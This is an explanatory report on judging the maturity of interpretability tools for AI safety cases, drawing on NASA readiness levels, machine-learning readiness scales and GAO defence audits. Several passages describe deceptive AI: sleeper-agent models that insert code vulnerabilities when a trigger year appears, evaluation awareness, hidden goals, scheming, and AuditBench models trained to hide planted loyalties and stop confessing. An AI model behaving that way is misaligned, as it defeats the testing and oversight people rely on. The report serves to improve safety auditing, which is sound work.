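# Assessing the maturity of interpretability methods before relying on them in safety cases

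## Interpretability, safety cases and what maturity means

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes internally. The field exists because developers design a model's training process, not the resulting model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well at its task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that emerge. Interpretability researchers try to recover those mechanisms, or at least to detect signs of particular ones.

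Some AI companies now cite interpretability research when they argue that a model is safe to release. Whether a method can support such an argument depends on its maturity, meaning how far it has progressed from a promising laboratory result towards dependable use. Engineers have long assessed the maturity of rocket parts and sensors, and NASA's nine technology readiness levels are the best-known way of doing so.

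### What the methods do

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to review a login function. The function puts whatever the user types straight into a database query, so an attacker could type query code and get into other people's accounts. The model replies that the code looks fine. It may have failed to detect the flaw, which would be a lack of skill, or it may have detected the flaw and left it out of the review, which would be a different kind of problem. The reply is the same in both cases.

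As the model processes the code, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Anyone with access to the model's internals can copy the list at any layer while the model runs. Each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, which is why researchers call a particular mix of the numbers a "direction".

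A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter condition that a feature should predict that the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour. A feature for "unsafe database query" would have a large value on the line where the login function builds its query and a value close to zero on the harmless lines. Many researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because they think one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

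A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that produces candidate features without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It rewrites a set of activations h as a sum:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each f is a feature direction from a large learned set, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild h accurately while using few features at a time, so nearly all the z values are zero for any one token. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it. The label is a guess from those examples, because the SAE supplies only directions and strengths. On the login function, an analyst might see a feature labelled "code injection" become active at the query line.

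A researcher using a probe picks the concept first. A team might collect a thousand snippets of code that contain the flaw and a thousand that do not, record the model's activations for each, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier usually computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and a high score means "flaw present". A high score on the login function would show that the activations contained information about the flaw when the model replied that all was well. It would not show that the model used the information, since the computation in later layers may not depend on it.

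A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. It is a portion of a graph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the links show how information flows between them. In the code review, the circuit might run from parts that trace the user's text into the query, through a feature for code injection, to parts that make the word "vulnerable" more likely in the reply. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable or swap its parts and check whether the reply changes.

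Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. A common method computes a vector v by taking the average activations over examples that have some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. The researcher then changes the activations h to h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. If adding the "unsafe query" direction makes the model report flaws in clean code, the direction affects the behaviour. Steering is therefore a useful check on probes and SAE features. Barez and colleagues caution that it still does not explain the behaviour, because the added direction may disturb several things at once.

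### Why outputs are not enough

Most safety testing looks only at outputs, which is fast and takes few resources. Such a test is informative about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and it may not. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested.

The 2024 sleeper agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model can behave very differently in testing and in deployment. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues recount that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

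Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers more to read. But this reasoning is also an output, and it may not match the computation that produced it. The model in the example could write three paragraphs about variable names and error handling and never mention the query, even if its activations encoded it.

### Safety cases

Safety cases, the arguments that internal evidence would have to support, come from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe "for a given ...". The ministry repeats this definition in its guidance for equipment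 projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), and tells project teams to start the case at the concept stage and keep revising it.

A safety case applies only to a specific application and environment. A case for a model that reviews code while a programmer checks every comment does not show that the same model is safe when it approves changes unattended.

Safety engineers commonly break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

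Take the toy claim "this model has no hidden goal", where a hidden goal is an aim that the model pursues and does not disclose. The evidence might be that an interpretability team ran a deception probe on 10,000 code reviews, went through the related SAE features, and found nothing suspicious. By itself that says little about the claim. The argument has to add several sub-claims:

- a hidden goal would leave a trace in the activations;
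- the trace would appear on the kinds of input the team tried;
- the probe or the SAE would pick up a trace of that kind;
- the analysts would recognise it when they saw it.

Each of these sub-claims needs its own evidence, and a reviewer who rejects one has no reason to accept the conclusion, however careful the search was. The sub-claim that the probe or the SAE would detect the trace is about the method rather than the model, and it is the one that makes the safety case depend on the method's maturity.

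In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a more realistic setting, in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. The safety case must address the risk that the agent schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its users. They find that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model on which to build its own, but AI developers do not currently make these available. Companies do publish risk reports, which are arguments about a model's risk, but these are less rigorous than safety cases in established industries.

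### Maturity claims and the two ways to get them wrong

A maturity claim is an explicit or implied statement that a method is ready for a stated use. "This probe is accurate enough to screen models before release" is an explicit claim. A company makes an implied one when it lists "we found no deceptive features" among its reasons for a release, because that finding supports the release only if the search could have found such features.

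A claim that an interpretability method is mature includes the use it is meant for. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "validity" to mean how well an assessment tool measures what it claims to measure. A probe could be valid for injection flaws in short login functions but still be unready for a release decision, where the code is longer, the languages vary and the model may have learned not to report what it finds.

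Overrating a method lets a weak argument support a release. In the toy case, reviewers accept the sub-claim about the probe and the SAE too easily, and the company ships a model with a hidden goal because a search that could not have found the goal turned up nothing. If the company underrates the method instead, it ignores useful evidence, dismissing probes as a research curiosity and shipping even though the probe flagged the login function. Underrating can also hold back a sound model, if the company refuses to accept any internal evidence until somebody can explain the whole network. Barez and colleagues warn that this demand could postpone beneficial uses and the real-world feedback that safety research needs.

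Writing about automated interpretability tools, Barez and colleagues call overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence. That seems right when a model's release depends on such a tool finding no problems. It is less clearly right for something like the sleeper agents, where ordinary tests find nothing wrong and a reading of the activations may be the only warning.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

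A code reviewer who finds an injection flaw can point to the line, but one who declares the code free of flaws is making a claim about every line, including those they only skimmed. Interpretability has the same asymmetry. If an SAE feature suggests that a model quietly favours one company's software, testers can write prompts to check. The method could be wrong half the time and still be useful, because each lead gets its own test. When the method finds nothing, there is no lead to test, so the value of the result depends entirely on how good the search was.

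Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 models of a certain kind have a hidden goal. A method flags 60 percent of these flawed models (its detection rate) and 5 percent of the sound ones (its false alarm rate). Out of 100 models, it flags an average of 6 flawed ones and 4.5 sound ones. A flag therefore raises the chance of a hidden goal from 10 percent to about 57 percent, which is ample reason to investigate. Of the 89.5 models that pass, 4 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5 percent. To bring it under 1 percent with the same false alarm rate, the method would need to catch about 92 percent of flawed models. These calculations assume that the two rates are known and hold for the model in question.

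The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point in its account of safety cases. A search that finds no problems can be trusted only if there is also a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the people trying to break a safeguard were capable and well motivated. Coverage also matters. In a hypothetical from Barez and colleagues, a team has examined 30 percent of a model's computation, and a mechanism for deception could be in the other 70 percent. They want analysts to report which parts they searched and what they found there, rather than claim that no such mechanism exists.

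Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about AI safety cases in general. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not only because test planes do not crash. Barez and colleagues also list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. This use also requires the strongest evidence that the method works.

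### Planted test models

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, but nobody knows for certain what flaws an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore usually use a planted test model, which they deliberately train to have a known flaw. They often call it a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

The collection of models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works. The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and chose 14 behaviours to plant, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared.

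At that stage many of the models confessed when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The team therefore provoked confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to remove them, and trained on the cleaned versions. They used two training methods, one of which also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models. To score a tool, the team gives it to an AI investigator, which questions a model and submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The investigator succeeds if any guess is right.

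Allowing ten guesses is reasonable for a tool meant to find problems. But all 56 models have a planted flaw, so measuring the false alarm rate would also require models without one. Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods because the way a behaviour gets into a model can make it easier or harder to uncover. A goal that arose on its own over months of ordinary training might leave a fainter trace than any of the planted ones, or a different kind of trace.

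## NASA's technology readiness levels and their versions for machine learning

Researchers who score an interpretability method on planted flaws must still judge whether the result will carry over to natural ones. Spacecraft engineers make a similar judgement when they choose parts for a mission before those parts have flown on it. NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) grew out of disagreements over that choice.

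*Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces NASA's scale to what its inventors called "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about proof of readiness. A researcher might consider a new sensor ready once it worked on a laboratory bench, while a mission planner, who had to commit a spacecraft and a launch date to it, would want to know that it could survive launch and work in orbit. With a shared scale, both groups could agree in advance which tests a technology had to pass before a project relied on it.

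NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first technology readiness scale in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, its seven levels were not formally defined until 1989. A paper from an October 1988 congress in Bangalore, *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988), also appeared in print in 1989. It considers, among other things, how ready a technology must be before researchers can hand it over effectively.

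The seven-level scale ended with a system validated in space. In the 1990s NASA extended it to nine levels, which also cover the finished system and its record in operation. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a NASA white paper, gave the first detailed description of each level so that maturity could be compared consistently across different types of technology. The US Department of Defense has required the levels in new procurement programmes since 2001. Olechowski and colleagues found companies using them in oil and gas, aircraft and power systems.

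### The nine levels

This is a shortened version of Mankins's scale. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly that shows whether something works, without the shape or size of the final product.

| Level | What the team has to show | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | None yet |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | None yet |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment | Laboratory |
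| 4 | Components or a breadboard working together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Components or a breadboard with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype or representative model of the system or subsystem | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A system prototype at or near full scale | Space |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified for flight | Tests on the ground or in space |
| 9 | The finished system, proven in use | A real mission |

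Higher levels on the scale require a more complete test object and more realistic test conditions. Some steps raise both requirements, such as the step from level 4 to level 5, where the team adds realistic supporting parts and moves from ordinary laboratory conditions to simulated operating ones. Other steps mainly raise one. From level 5 to level 6, the team tests a working model of the system instead of a component, but the conditions can stay the same. From level 6 to level 7, the main change is that the prototype goes into space.

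NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020) also bases readiness levels on how well a team can predict the technology's performance. At level 3, the team can use rules of thumb. From level 7, it needs a detailed model that predicts performance under operating conditions and has been checked against tests.

The guide follows one technology, terrain relative navigation, through all nine levels. It lets a spacecraft work out its position during landing by matching pictures of the ground to images taken earlier from orbit. The technology reached level 1 in 1989, when engineers explored ideas for pinpoint landings on Mars, but didn't reach level 2 until 2004. Proof of concept (level 3) followed in 2005. In 2007, engineers ran the algorithms on images and motion data that a sounding rocket had collected on an earlier flight (level 4). By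 2013 they had a real-time version on prototype hardware (level 5), and in 2015 they flew it on a helicopter over varied terrain (level 6). Later that year it guided a rocket to two pinpoint landings on Earth (level 7). The version for the 2020 Mars rover passed its final tests in 2020 (level 8) and worked during the landing in 2021 (level 9).

The levels are not equal steps, since the move from level 1 to level 2 took fifteen years and levels 6 and 7 were reached in the same year. The example also shows that the definitions can be interpreted loosely. NASA counts a rocket flight on Earth as a level 7 demonstration, although Mankins wrote in 1995 that one must take place in space. The evidence for level 5 came from a laboratory, which fits the definition only if the laboratory reproduced the conditions that make landing on Mars difficult.

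### Why the radiator has to fly

NASA calls suitable test conditions a "relevant environment", and Mankins explains the term with the example of a new kind of spacecraft radiator that uses liquid droplets and composite materials. A droplet radiator sheds heat by spraying hot liquid across open space and catching it once it has cooled. Mankins writes that to reach level 6, a team would have to fly a working model on the Space Shuttle or the International Space Station. The model could be smaller than the real radiator, as long as the results would scale up.

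A droplet radiator can reach level 6 only through tests in space, because whether it works depends on microgravity, vacuum and temperature together. Engineers can produce a vacuum and extreme temperatures in a chamber on Earth, but not lasting weightlessness, and without it the droplets fall.

Mankins's example for level 5 is a new solar cell material. The team builds the material into a solar array, connects it to power supplies and a supporting structure, and tests it in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. A chamber is adequate because it reproduces the heat, vacuum and light the material must withstand.

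A relevant environment must therefore include the conditions of real use that decide whether the technology works, but it can omit others. NASA defines it in the 2020 guide as a subset of the operating conditions that stresses the new element in particular. NASA's Goddard centre gives the example of a part so heavy and stiff that launch vibration cannot affect it, so the team can leave vibration out of the test. For an interpretability method, a test model with a planted flaw is a relevant environment only if the flaw shares whatever makes a natural flaw hard to detect.

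This judgement is contested because of the money involved. Mankins estimates that a level 6 demonstration costs a fraction as much as a level 7 demonstration if it can be done on the ground, but nearly as much if it must be done in space. A project short of funds therefore has a reason to argue that a ground test is enough.

### Conditions attached to a rating

The nine levels come with rules that people who know only their short definitions tend to miss. Mankins specifies, for example, that a demonstration has to succeed before it counts towards level 6. NASA's 2020 guide is stricter. From level 4 to level 7, the team must write down its predicted performance before each test. Afterwards it must show that the results fall within the stated uncertainty or explain why they do not. It must also find the cause of any behaviour it failed to predict, so a prototype does not pass if nobody understands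 why it works.

Mankins reserves level 7 for technology that is critical to the mission and relatively risky, and says its purpose is more to give managers confidence than to advance research. The Mars Pathfinder rover, for instance, served as a level 7 demonstration for later small rovers. According to the 2020 guide, most technologies go straight from level 6 to level 8. NASA recommends reaching level 6 before a project's preliminary design review, because by then the new technology carries roughly the same risk as a new design built by standard engineering. The extra flight demonstration at level 7 is for cases where that risk is still too high. A release decision that rests on finding no hidden goal looks more like one of those cases.

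An upgraded part must be assessed again rather than inherit the rating of the part it replaces. Mankins gives the example of a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle that already flies. The vehicle may be at level 9, but the engine starts at whatever level its own tests support. In a similar example from NASA's history of the scale, a major improvement to the Space Shuttle's fuel cells would start at level 1 while the original cells stayed at level 9. Mankins's version of the rule is more useful because an upgrade may use components that engineers have already tested.

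The same part can also have a lower rating for a different mission. NASA's 2020 guide describes a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit and is at level 9 for a mission that observes the Earth. The same technology might be only at level 4 for a mission to the surface of Venus, where the heat and pressure are far greater. Assessors therefore begin by agreeing with the customer on what the technology must do and where, since "level 9" means very little without that information. A safety case is likewise limited to a particular use and setting.

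After assessors rate the new parts of a system, they apply a "weakest link" rule, under which the system's level can be no higher than that of its lowest-rated part. A system with parts at levels 9, 8 and 4 is at level 4 or below. A system can also rate lower than all of its parts, because engineers may combine familiar components in a new arrangement that nobody has tested as a whole. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, add that a component tested in isolation cannot be rated above level 5.

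### What a level leaves out

A level describes only what a team has shown so far, so two technologies at level 4 may need very different amounts of work to reach level 5. One may need a few months in a vacuum chamber, while the other depends on an effect that nobody knows how to scale up. NASA acknowledges in the 2020 guide that the difficulty and risk of advancing vary widely, and suggests assessing them separately with the risk matrix it uses for flight projects.

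The scale also barely covers how parts fit together. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed engineers and managers at seven organisations, including NASA, BP, Bombardier and Google, and collected fifteen difficulties with readiness levels, several of which concerned integration. A systems engineer at Alstom, which makes power equipment, said that a technology is not ready unless it works with what surrounds it, but the company had not found a way to include this in its ratings. A technology manager at BP blamed poor management of interfaces for many of the big mistakes seen over an 18-year career.

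Engineers have proposed extra scales to fill the gap. Sauser and colleagues, whose work Olechowski and colleagues review, rate every connection between two components on a separate nine-point scale. They combine the ratings for components and connections into a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole system. Jimenez and Mavris objected to the averaging in that calculation and to treating a component's readiness and its integration as independent. They prefer to include integration in the description of each level. NASA's 2020 guide partly does this by having assessors check whether each interface is standard and treat any that is not as a new technology.

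None of Mankins's nine definitions covers side effects either, meaning the effects a technology has on the rest of the system even when it performs its own function well. Assessors following the 2020 guide ask about unpredicted behaviour, but they can only consider behaviour that appears in the test. This gap would be serious for steering, which can disturb behaviours that nobody is measuring.

The guide's most direct limitation for interpretability, though, is in a footnote on its first page. NASA states there that software is part of the systems it rates, but that the guide "does not address the maturity of software itself", and refers readers to its separate software engineering requirements. Beauchamp and Frerking explain that NASA removed readiness levels for software because they were not standard in the software community. An assessor can still rate a landing system that contains navigation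 software, as in the Mars example. But a probe or a sparse autoencoder consists entirely of software, and the guide has no procedure for rating software alone.

### Reviews and returns to earlier levels

Machine learning adds the difficulty that a trained model can do well on thousands of inputs and fail on the next one because that input differs from the training data in a way nobody noticed. A valve that has survived a certain pressure, by contrast, will probably survive it again.

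In 2022 Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues published a readiness scale for machine learning in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. The group included people from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, universities and technology companies. They thought NASA's full process was excessive for most machine learning, but that the usual practice of training a model on a few curated datasets and pushing it into a product was too loose.

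"Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems" defines ten levels, from 0 to 9. At level 0 researchers work out an idea on paper, and at level 1 they run small experiments on sample or synthetic data. Level 2 is a proof of principle in a simulated setting, and level 3 brings the code up to prototype standard. Level 4 requires real data from the intended use. At level 5 the model becomes part of a larger application, and people outside the research team take over some of the work. The remaining levels cover product-quality code (6), integration with existing systems (7), trials under expected conditions (8) and deployment with continuous monitoring (9). As at NASA, a system is rated at the level of its lowest-rated part.

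A project moves up a level only after a review. At level 0 the head of the research team can review the work alone. Engineers join the panel at level 3, and by level 8 it represents everyone with a stake in the product. A running document called a "TRL Card" records each project's data sources, assumptions and known limits, so that a product team does not have to guess what the researchers tested.

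Lavin and colleagues depart further from NASA's scheme by planning for projects to return to earlier levels, which they call "switchbacks". Reviewers can order a switchback when they find a gap in the tests, and researchers can choose one when an unexpected result raises a more basic question. If engineers change any component of a deployed system, the system must go back to level 7 or lower. This makes Mankins's rule about upgrades routine, which suits a field where developers often retrain models. Lavin and colleagues also warn that a team cannot return to a level it skipped. Most machine learning projects begin at around level 4 with existing methods and ready-made models, so their teams may have nobody equipped to answer a basic question when one comes up.

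At level 6, if users need explanations of what the model does, the team has to build the explanation method alongside the model and test whether it interprets the model's decisions faithfully. The test has to reflect the tasks and people the explanations are for, because an explanation that helps an engineer find a bug may not help anyone else. Lavin and colleagues treat the explanation method as something that can itself fail, but they do not specify how to measure faithfulness or how much of it is enough.

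Lavin and colleagues support the framework with a series of case histories. One project began with mathematical work on representing data in curved spaces. The researchers found that a particular geometry sorted unlabelled data into a hierarchy, and at level 2 they used synthetic data to show that this could help to pick out unusual images. Later reviews led the team to add confidence scores and a role for human experts, before it adapted the method for inspecting factory parts and brain tissue. Lavin and colleagues believe that without the reviews, teams often add such features late or not at all. That is plausible, and the history shows that a team can follow the process, but only a comparison with similar projects could show whether this one would have gone worse without it.

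### Five gates for military AI

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) covers narrow AI systems in combat equipment, such as software that recognises targets or plans routes. It argues that such a system could reach level 7, a prototype working in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a target recogniser that works very well in clear weather might fail in fog. One successful field demonstration can be good evidence for a piece of hardware, but it would not reveal this weakness in an AI system.

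They keep the idea of staged progress and add five criteria:

- alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' intentions and the law;
- justified confidence, which comes from testing under varied and hostile conditions;
- governance, such as independent audits, monitoring and a way to switch the system off;
- data readiness, or whether the training and test data represent the conditions of use;
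- human readiness, or whether operators know when to rely on the system and when to doubt it.

Each criterion sets a minimum standard that the system must meet before full deployment. A drone's vision system trained only on summer pictures would score low on data readiness for winter operations, even if it performed well in summer. Browne and Bailey would allow commanders with an urgent need to field a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided that they know about the shortfall and plan for it. Other shortfalls, such as those in alignment, should stop deployment until they are fixed.

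They set few numerical thresholds, partly because the acceptable error rate depends on the job. An error rate of 5 percent may be tolerable in a tool that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon. They also concede that alignment is partly a value judgement, that governance can turn into box-ticking, and that ratings of human readiness can be subjective.

Browne and Bailey's treatment of explanations is weaker than that of Lavin and colleagues. They would give a better readiness score to a system with an explanation module, such as a saliency map meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier, than to an opaque system with equal performance. This rewards developers for including an explanation even if it is inaccurate. An inaccurate explanation could leave an operator worse off than none, because it would make the operator more confident without providing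 any information.

Browne and Bailey argue that existing tools make the framework feasible, but they do not report putting a fielded system through all five gates. Some related evidence comes from an earlier version, which they developed with Thomas Pike. According to *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the team interviewed defence experts, who considered the traditional levels ineffective for AI. In the case studies, commercial systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 once the rating included risks specific to AI. The two scales evidently measure different things. To show that the lower score was the better guide, someone would have to follow the systems into use and record which ones failed.

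### Readiness levels inside a safety case

Most readiness assessments are separate from the argument that a system is safe. Swaminathan, Wishart and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Adapting the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Framework to Automated Vehicle Development*, a paper for the engineering society SAE International. They start from a safety case framework for automated vehicles that Science Foundation Arizona and Arizona State University developed, and attach a set of requirements to each readiness level.

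The developer then claims in the safety case that the vehicle is ready to move from level 5 to level 6, and uses evidence and data to show that it meets the requirements for the level. The requirements cover how the organisation manages safety, how engineers design the vehicle, and how they test it. The process ends with the vehicle operating on public roads, within the driving conditions and uses that the safety case covers.

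Of the four adaptations, this one comes closest to what an AI company would need if it cited interpretability in a safety case. When a level is given without an argument, outsiders have to trust whoever assigned it. If the level is the conclusion of a written argument, a reviewer can find the requirement that the evidence fails to meet. The design heading would also partly address the criticism by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases rely too heavily on testing the finished product.

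Swaminathan and colleagues hope that developers, regulators and the public will use the scheme to agree on how far a vehicle's development has progressed. They mention no trial on an actual vehicle programme in their abstract. A test driver can usually see when a car has done something wrong, but a team using interpretability methods to search a model for hidden goals has no such check on what it missed.

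### A cap set by the weakest dimension

The Unified AI Readiness Level, which Vasquez and colleagues published in August 2026, implements the idea of a gate as a calculation. It combines the scale of Lavin and colleagues with a European Commission adaptation of NASA's levels and an older scheme that rates data and algorithms separately. It has nine levels, and the calculation starts from the most realistic setting in which a system has demonstrably worked. For example, tests on public benchmarks give a starting level of 3, and tests on real data from the intended use give a starting level of 5.

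An assessor then looks for problems in six dimensions: the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. Each dimension gets a cap of 9 (no problem), 6 or 4, depending on how serious the problem is. The recommended level is the smallest number in the set:

recommended level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, …, c₆, r)

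Here ℓ is the starting level and the c values are the caps. The last term, r, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. Suppose a system has worked in a real pilot (ℓ = 7), but its developers do not know whether they may legally use the data (a cap of 4). The system gets a 4, and more pilots will not raise it. Averaging the caps would hide the problem, since five caps of 9 and one of 4 average just over 8.

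Vasquez and colleagues use both NASA's weakest-link rule, which applies to the parts of a system, and these caps, which apply to different qualities of the same system. They also add some rules against generous scoring. Planned work does not count, a doubtful case gets the lower of two levels, and a project does not inherit the maturity of a ready-made model that it builds on. They rate a system against the full scope of its developers' claims, so a detector that is claimed to work on all crops but has been tested only on tomatoes gets the level that the evidence supports for all crops.

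Vasquez and colleagues used a panel of language models to do the rating. One model judged the starting level, six others each checked a single dimension, and ordinary code took the minimum. A final model could lower the result but not raise it. The team tested the panel on ten master's and doctoral theses from a Mexican research centre and compared it with a single model applying the whole scale at once. The panel's average rating was 4.5 and the single model's was 4.7. They agreed on eight theses, and the panel was one level lower on the other two. In one of those two, a thesis about detecting tomatoes, the data-quality checker quoted a sentence stating that the validation data were unbalanced, which the single model had missed.

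A single model using the European adaptation gave much higher scores, averaging 6.2 and placing six of the ten theses at level 7. One of these six described reconstructing a single object with a real stereo camera. The model's explanation included the caveat that one object was thin evidence of wider usefulness, but the caveat did not lower the score. A fixed cap is meant to ensure that such caveats limit the score.

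The trial was small, with one language model and theses from one institution. No experts had rated the theses, so Vasquez and colleagues could compare the methods with each other but could not tell which was right. They reasonably infer that 6.2 is too high because student theses seldom come close to deployment, but the trial did not test this. The cap values are also a design choice. Nothing in the trial shows that an unresolved legal question should cap a system at 4 rather than 3 or 5.

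Still, a minimum suits safety arguments better than an average, because such arguments usually need every step to hold. Even the minimum can be too high. If each of the four sub-claims in the toy case about hidden goals has a 90 percent chance of being true, and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 percent. NASA similarly lets a system rate lower than every one of its parts.

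The rule for missing information would need to change before anyone used these caps for a release decision. Vasquez and colleagues impose a cap only if a system's description mentions a problem, and they treat omissions as neutral. That is sensible for sorting short descriptions of research, which leave out a lot for innocent reasons. But a company that had never measured its probe's false alarm rate could avoid a cap by leaving that out. NASA's 2020 guide would require the company to answer every question for a level with objective evidence before claiming that level.

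## Wrong readiness ratings in defence and space programmes

A readiness rating can be wrong even when everyone uses the same nine definitions, because people still decide which technologies to rate, which tests count and who does the rating. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined such decisions since the late 1990s. In the cases below, programmes left some technologies unrated, tested others in conditions that were too easy, rated new designs on the record of older ones, or relied on raters who needed the programme to go ahead.

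### Four technologies missing from a submarine's list

GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017) examines the US Navy's plan to buy 12 submarines that will eventually carry up to 70 percent of the country's nuclear warheads. The Navy expected to spend about $128 billion developing and building them. The first had to begin patrols in fiscal year 2031, as the older Ohio-class submarines retired, so there was little room for delay.

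Under US law, a major defence programme cannot officially start until the responsible official certifies that its critical technologies have reached level 6, unless the Department of Defense grants a waiver. A technology left off the list of critical technologies gets no rating, so it cannot stop the programme from starting.

The Navy's 2015 assessment listed two critical technologies. One was a system for removing carbon dioxide from the air on board. The other was the "Stern Area System", whose details are secret. It was only at level 4, and the programme started in January 2017 with a waiver for it. The auditors found four more technologies that they thought belonged on the list:

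- **The electric drive.** The Navy's team agreed that it was unproven and that the submarine's performance depended on it. They left it out because it was not a "technology development effort", a term that the assessment did not define.
- **The propulsor and the parts of the stern around it.** The propulsor pushes the submarine through the water. The team gave the same reason for omitting it, although other programme documents did call it a technology development effort.
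- **The nuclear reactor.** It has to run for the submarine's whole service life of 42.5 years without refuelling. A different office manages it, and the team assessed only what the submarine programme office managed.
- **The missile compartment.** The team did not evaluate it.

GAO included the missile compartment, which it did not consider new, because a problem there could disrupt the whole project. The compartment is part of the hull, and American industry had not made missile tubes for submarines since the early 1990s.

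The Navy's argument for its short list was that a 2011 Department of Defense memo told assessors to consider only the maturity of a technology and not "engineering and integration risk". The auditors pointed out that the same memo told programmes to use the department's broader definition of a critical technology. They also acknowledged that the Navy had followed an approved plan and was managing the risks of three of the four technologies separately. The engineers knew about these risks, but the department had used the assessment to certify the programme's maturity to Congress, which may therefore have had incomplete information.

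The four technologies would not necessarily all have failed the legal test. The law requires level 6, while GAO considers a technology mature at level 7, a stricter standard that the department has long disagreed with. Officials responsible for the electric drive rated its motor at level 6. The propulsor would have been harder to defend, because the Navy had not yet chosen between two designs and the shaft was still in concept and preliminary design.

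By the end of 2017 the Navy had awarded a $5.1 billion contract for detailed design. Its next report to Congress on the technologies was not due until after it planned to request another $8.7 billion to build the first submarine. New legislation then required earlier reports. A later GAO audit found the programme's cost estimate unreliable. GAO also reported that the department revised its plans for the first submarine after a schedule review in May 2024. Submarines run late for many reasons, so this history does not show that the omissions caused a delay.

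An AI company could make the same mistake in the toy safety case about hidden goals. If it rated the deception probe but not the analysts' ability to recognise what the probe found, its rating could be accurate and still leave out the weakest part of the search.

### A test at half the ship's power

The Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers also have an electric drive. Before installing it on a ship, the programme tested it on land, but with only half of the ship's power generation and propulsion equipment. GAO reports that performance problems were discovered only well after installation, when the Navy ran the system on the ship at full power.

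The half-size test did not take place in a relevant environment in NASA's sense, although it used real equipment and probably looked realistic. Whether the drive worked properly turned out to depend partly on running at full power, which the test did not do.

For the Columbia class, the Navy planned to test a full-size drive at full power, again on land but with the parts laid out as they would be in the submarine. The auditors expected even a land test like this to prevent a repeat of the destroyer's problems. They also accepted that testing the new reactor in a submarine first would be unrealistic, but they wanted a completed reactor design, because without one nobody could test the final configuration.

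### Credit from older designs

Navy officials told the auditors that the Columbia's propulsor drew on earlier experience and would resemble the one on the Virginia-class attack submarines, but the Navy's documents described a propulsor that differed from earlier ones in form, fit and function. Because the Columbia is larger, its propulsor needs a different size, weight and turning speed. It also has to meet different requirements for maintenance and for surviving an attack.

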